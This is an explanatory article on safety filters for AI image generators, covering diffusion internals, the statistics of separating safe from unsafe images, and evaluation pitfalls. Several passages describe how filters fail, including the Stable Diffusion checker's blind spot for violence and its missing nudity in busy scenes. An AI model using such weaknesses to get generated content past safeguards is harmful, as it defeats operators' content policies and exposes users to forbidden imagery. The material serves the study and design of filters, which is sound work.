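# Filtering unsafe generated images by their features, and the assumption that safe and unsafe images separate

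## How an image generator works and where a filter can look

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Companies that run these generators have policies on which pictures they may release, and many enforce them with a filter. A feature-based filter converts the prompt, the half-finished picture or the finished picture into a list of numbers, its features, and blocks the request if the numbers fall in an "unsafe" region. This works only to the extent that benign images, which the policy allows, and unsafe images, which it forbids, have different features. Whether they do depends partly on the stage of generation at which the filter computes the features.

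### What counts as unsafe

Researchers often call unsafe images "not safe for work" (NSFW), but the label covers different things in different systems. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) uses seven categories: illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, has separate entries for extremism, political content and abuse, and a catch-all category that includes compromising depictions of real people. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety system from the Chinese company Alibaba, grades pornography and gore from 0 to 5. It also forbids five cartoon characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants, on intellectual-property grounds, but allows other copyrighted characters, such as Luffy.

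The same picture of SpongeBob is therefore unsafe under one policy and may be benign under another. Software often expresses such a policy as scores. For example, OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that accepts text and images and, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category.

### From prompt to picture

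Most current generators descend from the latent diffusion model, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The model saves computation by working on a smaller array, called the latent, instead of on pixels. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. At a compression factor of 8 per side, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each holding a few numbers. The compression loses little of importance because most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people barely perceive.

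Suppose a user types "a dog on the grass" into Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of latent diffusion models. A text encoder first converts the prompt into an embedding, a series of vectors with one for each word or piece of a word. The program then fills a latent with noise, which consists of random numbers. A whole number called the seed determines these numbers, so the same prompt and seed reproduce the same picture. In each of about 50 denoising steps, a neural network uses the embedding to predict the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that noise. Finally, the VAE decoder converts the clean latent into a picture in a single pass.

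The network learns to denoise from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They encode a real image as a latent $z_0$, choose a step $t$ at random, and mix in noise according to the forward noising equation:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25, for example, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. The network receives the mixture $z_t$, the step number and the text embedding, and predicts $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and $\epsilon$.

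Given $z_t$ and a prediction of the noise, we can solve the equation for an estimate of $z_0$, the finished latent. This one-step estimate matters for filters because it is available long before the last step. It is rough at the start, when many different pictures are still compatible with the noise, and improves as denoising proceeds.

Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which a latent should move along a path from noise to a finished image. These systems also allow a one-step estimate, which Wang and colleagues compute by multiplying the predicted velocity by the time remaining and adding the result to the current latent.

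The text enters the process through cross-attention, a mechanism that computes how strongly each word should influence each region of the latent. Stable Diffusion strengthens the effect with classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes one noise prediction with the prompt $s$ and another with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid s) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

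A larger $\gamma$ ties the picture more closely to the prompt.

Much of an image's content takes shape early in denoising. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered with blood in a bathroom for the first denoising step, then switched to a harmless prompt about a dog on the grass for the remaining steps. The final image still contained blood. This single example doesn't show how often that happens, but it explains why a filter might find something useful in a latent that looks like static to a person.

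The parts of this design have changed since 2021. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhang and Tang, 2024), a survey with coverage through 2026, describes how transformers, the architecture behind language models, have largely replaced the earlier U-Net as the denoising network. Text encoders have also grown, from CLIP to large language models and models that process text and images together. A filter that relies on one generator's inner layers may need retraining for the next one. Autoregressive generators instead produce an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence. They have no denoising steps, so a filter that monitors their inner state would need a different signal.

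### CLIP and cosine similarity

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder, and many filters also build on CLIP. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The researchers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Training compares every image in a batch with every text in it, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones.

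The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't change the result, because it depends only on their directions.

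A developer can use CLIP to build a filter with little effort. The text encoder turns a word such as "violence" into a concept vector, the image encoder turns a picture into another, and the filter blocks the picture if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also builds on CLIP, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. But CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, without reference to any content policy. If unsafe images lie apart from benign ones in its feature space, that is because the captions people write happen to follow the same distinctions as the policy. This is plausible for some categories, but for a rule that forbids one cartoon character and allows another, it depends on how finely the encoder distinguishes the two.

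### Where a filter can read features

A filter needs the least computation when it checks the prompt's embedding, which the generator has to compute anyway. It can then refuse a request before any denoising begins. Wang and colleagues average the prompt's vectors and pass the result to a small classifier with 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The separate text model they use for comparison has 282 million.

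The embedding cannot contain any information about the random starting latent, so a filter that reads only the prompt has to treat every image generated from it alike. Yet the same prompt can lead to a benign image with one seed and an unsafe image with another. Liu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, using different seeds. In I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users, 82.77% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe image, but only 32.28% of all the images were unsafe. So even among the prompts that gave at least one unsafe image, about 61% of the images were benign.

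The true share of prompts with mixed results may be lower than reported, because a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) labeled the images. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of benign images, about 40% of entirely benign sets of ten would contain at least one false flag. Mixed results do occur, though. Liu and colleagues show two images generated from the same suggestive sentence with different seeds, one a close-up of hands and the other containing sexual content.

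In-generation detection applies a filter to the generator's inner state, which reflects the effect of the seed. The features can be the outputs of an inner layer, the predicted noise, the one-step estimate or a rough decoding of the latent. Checking during generation saves time. Liu and colleagues place their classifier at the tenth denoising step and reach a decision in about 1.9 seconds on one graphics processor, whereas generating the whole picture and then checking it takes more than 10 seconds. Wang and colleagues check later, and avoid between 50% and 55.6% of the denoising steps when they stop a request.

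The saving applies only to requests that the filter blocks. A benign request still goes through every step, plus the work of the classifier, so the benefit to an operator depends on how much of its traffic is unsafe. Early latents are also noisy, and classifiers built for clean pictures do little better than guessing on them, according to *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Latents differ in shape and statistics from one generator to another, so a single classifier cannot work directly on all of them. Decoding each latent into an ordinary picture would give every generator a common format, but one pass through the VAE decoder takes about as long as three denoising steps in the timings of Liu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues replace the decoder with a simple linear formula, which cuts the conversion from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 but loses fine detail. In every variant, the filter's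 operator needs access to the generator's internals, which an outside customer of a commercial service does not normally have.

The finished image is the most informative thing to check because it is exactly what the user would receive. A filter that checks finished images needs no access to the generator and can serve several generators at once. However, by the time the check begins, the operator has already spent the compute to generate the whole image, and the user has waited for it.

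Operators can combine these positions. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI runs a language model over the request before generation. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks everything that enters the image generator, including pictures the user uploaded for editing. It also checks the final image before the user sees it.

### Blocking an image and changing the generator

A filter leaves the generator unchanged and controls which of its images are released. The alternative is to change the generator, or how it runs, so that it doesn't produce unsafe content. Developers can remove explicit pictures from the training data, or adjust a trained model until it no longer draws a given subject. A model adjusted to avoid nudity, for example, draws a clothed woman when asked for a naked one. Developers can also intervene while the model runs. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation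 in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) restricts the flow of unsafe information from the prompt, or from a reference picture, into the image being generated.

Altering the generator may give the user a usable picture where a filter would have returned a refusal, but it can also damage the model's handling of related benign subjects. Liu and colleagues add that this approach does not classify requests as safe or unsafe, so an operator cannot use it to allow content for some customers and block it for others. Wang and colleagues combine filtering and alteration in a system that blocks the worst prompts, modifies the embeddings of milder ones to try to produce a safe picture, and then checks the latent during denoising in case the modification failed.

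OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so the results do not describe ordinary traffic. In the hate category, 87.7% of prompts returned a safe image and the safety checks blocked 11.9%. In the sexual content category, only 10.4% returned a safe image, the checks blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to an unsafe image that passed every check. The blocked share includes prompts refused before generation, so the figures do not isolate the check on the finished picture, but they do indicate that the outcome for sexual content depended heavily on the filters.

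Methods that change how the generator runs can also depend on safe and unsafe images being separable. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method in which a small network predicts how unsafe the final image will be from the one-step estimate of the latent. That prediction helps train a separate component that intervenes in the denoising. If benign and unsafe images overlap in the features the small network uses, its errors can distort that component's training.

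## What it means for safe and unsafe images to be separable

Suppose an encoder turns every benign image that a service generates into a feature vector. A probability density $p$ describes how common these vectors are in each part of feature space, and another density, $q$, does the same for the vectors of unsafe images. In statistics, the two classes overlap wherever both densities are appreciably above zero. A vector from such a region could belong to either class, so any rule for classifying images there will misclassify some of them.

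### The lowest possible error

A filter amounts to a choice of a region $B$ to block. Let $P(B)$ be the probability that a benign image falls in this region and $Q(B)$ the probability that an unsafe image does. The false alarm rate, which is the share of benign images that the filter blocks, is then $P(B)$. The miss rate, the share of unsafe images that it releases, is $1 - Q(B)$. If the two classes are equally common, the share of all images that the filter gets wrong is

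$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - Q(B)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - \big(Q(B) - P(B)\big)\big]$$

The best filter therefore makes $Q(B) - P(B)$ as large as possible. It does so by blocking exactly the points where $q$ is greater than $p$, because each of these adds more to $Q(B)$ than to $P(B)$. The largest difference that any region can achieve is the total variation distance (TV):

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_B \big[Q(B) - P(B)\big] = 1 - \int \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)\, dx$$

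The integral measures the area that the two densities share. TV is 0 when the densities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The lowest possible error is $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$, so at a TV of 0.5 even the best filter misclassifies a quarter of the images.

*Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (Nielsen, 2014) derives this formula and a version for classes of unequal size, which weights each density by how common its class is. When unsafe images are rare, the minimum error is small even if the features are useless, because a filter that releases every image is wrong only about the few unsafe ones. It therefore helps to report misses and false alarms separately.

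Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for real images, so researchers work from samples. If a filter misses 5% of unsafe images and blocks 5% of benign ones, TV is at least 0.90 for images like those in the test, apart from sampling error. Poor results don't show that the classes overlap, because a filter with a different rule or more training data might do better.

### Linear boundaries and clusters

Many filters use a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and a flat boundary can fail to separate two classes even when they don't overlap. Suppose images have a single feature, and its value is between −1 and 1 for every safe image, below −2 for half of the unsafe images and above 2 for the other half. The total variation distance (TV) between the two classes is 1, and a rule that blocks every image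 with a value more than 1.5 away from zero makes no mistakes. A linear classifier has only one cutoff on this feature, so it catches at most half of the unsafe images unless it also blocks safe ones.

The unsafe images in this example form two clusters, and their average is zero, which is in the middle of the benign images. A filter that blocked images close to that average would misclassify almost every image. Unsafe images can therefore be separable from safe ones without forming one compact cluster.

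Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, found something similar in the text encoders of image generators. They collected 30 terms for each of seven unsafe categories and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them from benign terms. It caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms kept out of training, with a false alarm rate of 3.4%. But the unsafe terms were widely spread. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. The categories had no more in common with one another than unrelated benign subjects did, whereas groups of dog breeds clearly had more in common.

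The same classifier flagged 27.0% of benign terms near the boundary, such as those about combat sports or medical emergencies. TV and the false alarm rate therefore depend on what people ask for as well as on the encoder. A service for medical illustrators would have more overlap between safe and unsafe images than one whose customers mostly want landscapes.

### What an encoder can lose

An encoder can never increase TV. Any filter that reads features is also a filter on images, since it encodes the image and then decides, so the best filter on images must be at least as good as the best filter on features. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states the general result, the data processing inequality. For any function $F$, random or not,

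$$\mathrm{TV}\big(F(P), F(Q)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the images themselves and $F$ is the encoder. If an encoder shrinks each picture so much that a small hate symbol on a sleeve disappears, no classifier that reads only the encoder's output can recover the symbol.

Pixels are enough to separate safe from unsafe images in principle, but the rule is far too complicated to learn from a limited number of examples. Encoders are useful because a good one discards much of the information in an image and arranges the rest so that a simple rule can separate the two classes.

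The inequality also applies to the stages of generation. The same prompt and seed reproduce the same picture, so safe and unsafe images must be at least as separable by prompt and seed together as by the picture itself. To use this, however, a filter would have to work out which picture the generator would produce.

How much safe and unsafe images overlap before encoding depends on the policy. If the label depends only on the image, no image can be both safe and unsafe, so the total variation distance between the two classes is 1. Any overlap in feature space then comes from information the features discard. Two images with opposite labels can still be very similar, especially because a generator can often move from an allowed image to a forbidden one in small steps.

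Under other policies, whether an image is safe depends on context. A picture of a Nazi rally might be acceptable in a history lesson and forbidden as propaganda. The same pixels then belong to both classes, so a better image encoder cannot help unless the filter also receives the context. Disputed labels cause a similar problem. If 70% of reviewers consider a picture unsafe, any decision the filter makes will contradict the judgment of at least 30% of them.

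### A worked example with rare unsafe images

Suppose a filter reduces each image's features to one score. The scores of benign images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsafe images follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3.29. With the threshold halfway between the means, at 1.645, the filter catches 95% of unsafe images at a false alarm rate of 5%. The total variation distance (TV) between the two score distributions is 0.90.

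Researchers often summarize such a filter by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unsafe images caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random unsafe image scores higher than a random benign image, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. In this example, the difference between an unsafe and a benign score has a mean of 3.29 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(3.29/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.99, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$.

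Now suppose that 1% of the service's images are unsafe. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are unsafe and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 5% of the 9,900 benign images, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 blocked images, or 16%, are unsafe. A stricter threshold for blocking raises this share, but at a price:

| False alarm rate | Unsafe images caught | Share of blocked images that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
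| 5% | 95% | 16% |
| 1% | 83% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 85% |

A threshold of about 3.04 minimizes the total number of mistakes, with 52 per 10,000 images instead of 500, but 40 of those 52 are unsafe images that the filter releases. The operator still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss.

In a test with equal numbers of benign and unsafe images, 95% of the images blocked at the halfway threshold would be unsafe, so a balanced test can greatly overstate a filter's precision when unsafe images are rare. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers for abusive accounts. If about 5% of all accounts are abusive, those of child sexual abuse offenders are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier needs lower false-positive and false-negative rates to identify them with comparable precision.

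### Joining two filters

Operators often run two filters and block an image if either one flags it. This reduces misses and increases false alarms, by amounts that depend on how often the filters err on the same images. Suppose the filters have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and false alarm rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and their errors are independent within each class. The pair then misses an unsafe image with probability $m_1 m_2$, because both filters must miss it, and blocks a safe image with probability $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$. If all four rates are 5%, the pair misses 0.25% of unsafe images and blocks 9.75% of safe ones.

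Correlated errors add a term to each formula:

$$m = m_1 m_2 + \rho_u \sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

$$f = f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2 - \rho_b \sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

Here $\rho_u$ is the correlation between the two filters' errors on unsafe images, and $\rho_b$ is the correlation between their errors on benign images. The table assumes that $\rho_u = \rho_b$ and that 1% of images are unsafe.

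| Filters | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of blocked images that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% | 12% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 5% | 5% | 16% |

Adding an independent second filter reduces the miss rate more than lowering the first filter's threshold does, for the same share of benign images blocked. If the operator in the earlier example lowered the single filter's threshold until it also blocked 9.75% of benign images, the miss rate would fall only to 2.3%. A perfectly correlated second filter adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example in which ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The overall probability of failure is still 0.1 if they always fail together, but one in ten billion if they fail independently.

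The worst case is when errors are highly correlated on unsafe images but weakly correlated on benign ones, because false alarms then accumulate while misses hardly fall. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a stool test for bowel cancer that catches 90.0% of cancers and has a false alarm rate of 9.9%. If the errors were independent, taking the test twice and counting either positive would catch 99.0% of cancers. In the actual data, the second test found no cancer that the first had missed, but it added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Only ten patients had cancer, so the result for misses is uncertain.

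Image filters that share an encoder are likely to have correlated misses, because none of them can use information the encoder discarded. A prompt filter and a filter on the finished image are more likely to miss different unsafe images, but their separate miss rates can't show whether they do. To find out, an operator has to test both filters on the same images and count the unsafe ones that both miss.

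### What each kind of evidence shows

Researchers often test for separation with a linear probe, a linear classifier they train on the features of a frozen network, whose parameters stay fixed. They then measure the probe's error rate on images it wasn't trained on. A low error rate shows that a flat boundary separates the classes for images of this kind. A high error rate may mean that the classes overlap, that the boundary between them is curved, or that the probe had too little training data.

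Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the error of probes on language models (1 − AUROC) changes with the amount of data. In one family of models, they trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes on the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labeled examples to get halfway from chance to their lowest error, while probes on the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 240. The error with a million labels also fell with model size, from 0.18 to 0.056. Safe and unsafe images that separate poorly with a small encoder and a few hundred labels might therefore still separate well with a larger encoder.

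AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common unsafe images are. This is an advantage, but it also means that AUROC leaves out things an operator needs to know. For example, two filters can both have an AUROC of 0.99 but make different errors. The first scores 1% of unsafe images below every benign image and ranks everything else correctly, so it can catch 99% of unsafe images with no false alarms. The second scores 1% of benign images above every unsafe image, so it can't catch anything without also blocking that 1%. If 1% of all images are unsafe, about half of what the second filter blocks will be benign. Reporting the miss rate at a stated, low false alarm rate would show the difference between the two filters.

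Some researchers report a cosine gap, which is the average cosine similarity of unsafe images to a concept vector minus that of benign images. How well the gap separates the classes depends on the spread within each class. Suppose the averages are 0.28 and 0.22 and both classes follow bell curves. A threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about one image in 700 if each class has a standard deviation of 0.01, but 31% of images if the standard deviation is 0.06.

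Papers on filters also present two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding). For example, *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses t-SNE to plot the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts. t-SNE converts the distances between feature vectors into probabilities that two points are neighbors, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their positions match those probabilities as closely as possible.

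Clusters in a t-SNE plot can look much more distinct than they are in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same plot as data with strong separation. Adding a constant to every squared distance between points does not change the plot, even when the constant is large enough to make all points almost equally far apart. The order of distances also stays the same, so a plot may correctly show which points are closest to each other but exaggerate the gap between groups. t-SNE can also fail to show real clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets with clear clusters that do not appear in the plots, whatever the settings.

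Even an accurate t-SNE plot doesn't give a miss rate or a false alarm rate. Standard t-SNE arranges a fixed set of points and has no rule for placing a new image. The plot can suggest that a probe is worth training, but the probe's errors on held-out images are the evidence of how well safe and unsafe images separate.

### When the classes come from different datasets

All of these measures compare a sample of benign items with a sample of unsafe ones, and researchers often take the two from different sources. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained their detector on 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 benign captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. These sets differ in more than safety, since the I2P prompts are requests to an image generator and the COCO captions describe existing photographs. A classifier can use any difference that goes along with the label, a problem known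 as confounding, and doing so will improve its score on a test set from the same two sources.

Differences between datasets can be easy to detect. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. None of the collections was designed to have distinctive contents, but the network was right 84.7% of the time on new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The features it learned also helped to classify objects, so Liu and He concluded that such networks learn patterns that carry some meaning.

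Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that much of the signal is unrelated to what the images show. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to one format leaves faint traces. When they gave trained networks meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to the collection in which that size was most common.

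They also measured three kinds of separation on the same images. A linear probe on frozen features identified an image's source with 66.91% accuracy, and also training the final stage of the encoder raised this to 85.67%. Grouping the features into three clusters without labels matched the sources only 46.95% of the time. So the sources were fairly easy to tell apart with training, even though they did not form natural clusters.

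Filters built on CLIP may be especially prone to this problem. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen encoders and found that those trained to match images with text, as CLIP is, retained the most information about how an image had been processed. A linear classifier could recognize the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy from the features of some of these encoders. If a researcher collected unsafe images from a website that compresses its files heavily and benign ones from a clean photo archive, a probe could score well by detecting compression.

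Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the inner states of language models to recognize malicious requests, and reached more than 98% accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets. They then made malicious requests harmless while keeping their form, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these as benign. When the same harmless requests were rephrased in a different form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes on the original test, which suggests that the test didn't require any understanding of harm.

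Wu and Wei address the problem with minimal pairs, two examples that are identical except for the part that determines the label. One of their pairs consists of a question about printing passable banknotes and a question about printing stage money. Both examples have the same source, length and format, so these features cannot be used to predict the label. A comparable test for images would use pairs from the same generator, with the same size and file format, that differ only in the forbidden content.

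### The assumptions behind a filter

A good result on a well-designed test still describes only the images in that test. For a filter to work as well in use, several further assumptions have to hold:

- The features keep what the policy cares about, even when that is only the difference between two cartoon characters.
- The labels are stable. Different reviewers give an image the same label, and the policy in force is the one that the training labels reflect.
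- The images in use resemble the training images in subject, style and generator, and benign requests are about as close to the boundary as they were in the test.
- Nobody chooses inputs in order to cross the boundary. A miss rate is an average over ordinary unsafe images, and it doesn't apply to someone who searches for the exceptions.
- Unsafe content is compact enough for the method. A filter that measures closeness to a few concept vectors depends heavily on this, while a trained classifier can cope with scattered unsafe subjects if its training data cover them.

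## Filters that read the finished image

Each kind of filter for finished images can only block regions of feature space with a certain shape. If the unsafe images don't fit that shape, the filter makes errors even when safe and unsafe images don't overlap.

### Concept thresholds in Stable Diffusion

The Stable Diffusion safety checker dates from 2022. Its developers published the code without explaining the design, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the algorithm from the code. The checker uses CLIP to encode the finished picture as a vector $u$ of 768 numbers. It also stores the embeddings of 17 sensitive concepts, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, and three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. Each of the 20 has its own threshold. The checker then takes two steps:

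1. It computes the cosine similarity between $u$ and each special care concept. If any of them exceeds its threshold, the checker sets an adjustment $\delta$ to 0.01. Otherwise $\delta$ is 0.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between $u$ and each sensitive concept. It blocks the picture if, for any concept $i$ with threshold $\tau_i$,

$$\cos(u, c_i) > \tau_i - \delta$$

The thresholds for the 17 concepts range from 0.18 to 0.22, with "nude" at 0.19. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude" and is well below the threshold for everything else (these similarities are invented). The checker releases it. If the picture also had a similarity of 0.23 to a special care concept with a threshold of 0.20, the threshold for "nude" would drop to 0.18 and the checker would block the picture.

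A threshold on cosine similarity blocks every vector within a certain angle of the concept vector, so the blocked region is a cone. For a threshold of 0.19, the angle is about 79 degrees. A cone this wide still excludes nearly all random directions, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero. The filter blocks 17 such cones. The design therefore assumes that unsafe images cluster around phrases that a developer can list in advance, and that benign images stay outside the cones.

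The developers had released the 17 concept vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran long lists of words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for matching vectors. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex. Violence and gore, including violent pictures of children, passed the filter because none of the concepts covered them. These misses therefore aren't evidence that violent and benign pictures overlap in CLIP's feature space.

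The false alarms are more informative about the features. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit, but it blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP placed the Trump pictures close to the concept "nsfw", so the region the checker blocked around that word included benign pictures. Raising the threshold would have released them, along with any unsafe pictures at the same distance.

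The checker also tends to miss nudity in a busy scene. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture, and everything else in the scene pulls that vector away from the concept. A rough model treats the vector as a sum of equally long, mutually perpendicular parts, one for each object. If a nude figure alone has a similarity of 0.26 to "nude" (an invented number) and the other objects are unrelated to nudity, the similarity for $n$ objects is $0.26/\sqrt{n}$. One additional object reduces it to 0.184, below the threshold. In one type of scene that Rando and colleagues tried, explicit content passed the filter about half of the time. They suggested checking parts of the picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

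### Learned prompts and linear probes

Q16 replaces the developer's list of phrases with two vectors that it learns from labeled images. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, describe it as a classifier that predicts whether an image is morally positive or negative. The two vectors, $p_+$ and $p_-$, are "soft prompts", which occupy the place of text embeddings but need not correspond to any actual words. Q16 flags an image if its CLIP vector is closer to $p_-$ than to $p_+$. When all three vectors have length 1, this condition is

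$$u \cdot (p_- - p_+) > 0$$

The boundary is flat and passes through the origin. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so Q16 flags an image with similarities of 0.23 to $p_-$ and 0.21 to $p_+$, even though both numbers are small. Every image falls on one side or the other, so Q16 can flag subjects that nobody listed, such as gore, if they lie on the same side as the negative training images.

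The labels come from SMID, a collection of real-world images, and concern morality, so they may not match a company's content policy. A policy could allow a news photograph of a famine even if it is labeled morally negative, and could forbid a picture of a cartoon character that has no obvious moral value.

Linear probes learn both the weights and the threshold from labeled images. Qu and colleagues list two such filters that use CLIP: LAION's NSFW detector, trained on part of the LAION-400M image collection, and MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images. LAION is an organization that supplies image data for machine learning, and it has used its detector to report unsafe images in its own collections, which include LAION-400M.

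If the vectors have length 1, Q16 and a linear probe are both linear classifiers, and the safety checker is a set of 17 linear classifiers. They differ mainly in where their weights come from.

| Rule | Source of the weights | Threshold | Region it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Embeddings of 17 chosen phrases | Fixed in advance for each phrase | 17 overlapping cones |
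| Q16 | Difference between two learned prompts | Zero | One half of feature space |
| Linear probe | Labeled images | Learned, and adjustable | One side of a flat boundary |

Weights learned from labeled images can correct for misleading similarities. Suppose a nude portrait scores 0.9 on a bare-skin feature and 0.1 on a water feature, while a swimmer in a swimsuit scores 0.7 on both. A filter that blocks everything above 0.6 on the skin feature blocks both images. A probe that subtracts the water score from the skin score gives the portrait 0.8 and the swimmer 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. But if a nude swimmer scores 0.9 for skin and 0.7 for water, the same probe gives only 0.2. It would release that image unless similar examples in the training data had led to different weights.

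A developer can also attach several probes, or heads, to one encoder, with a different direction for each unsafe category, and block an image if any head flags it. However, if two images are both below the threshold of every linear head, so is any image whose features lie on a straight line between theirs. The filter therefore can't block a group of unsafe images that lies directly between two groups of benign ones without also blocking some of the benign images. A head with an extra layer of nonlinear units can bend the boundary around such a group, but it usually needs more training data to do so reliably.

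Commercial services also classify images from their embeddings. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents a classifier for child sexual abuse material. The system converts each image or video into an embedding and permanently deletes the original before classifying the embedding, which avoids storing illegal material.

NudeNet uses an image network called Xception instead of CLIP. Its developers trained the whole network on labeled real-world images, so both the features and the final boundary adapt to the task. A flat boundary in those features can correspond to a very complicated one among the original images. But the network learns only from its labeled examples, without the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP.

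### Models that read a written policy

Changing the policy for any of these filters requires new concepts, new training or a new threshold. A vision-language model can instead take the policy as part of its input. Its image encoder typically produces many vectors, each for a small patch of the image, and a connecting network converts them into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the written policy and predicts an answer such as "safe" or "unsafe". Because each patch has its own vector, a small detail in a busy scene is not necessarily lost by averaging over the whole image.

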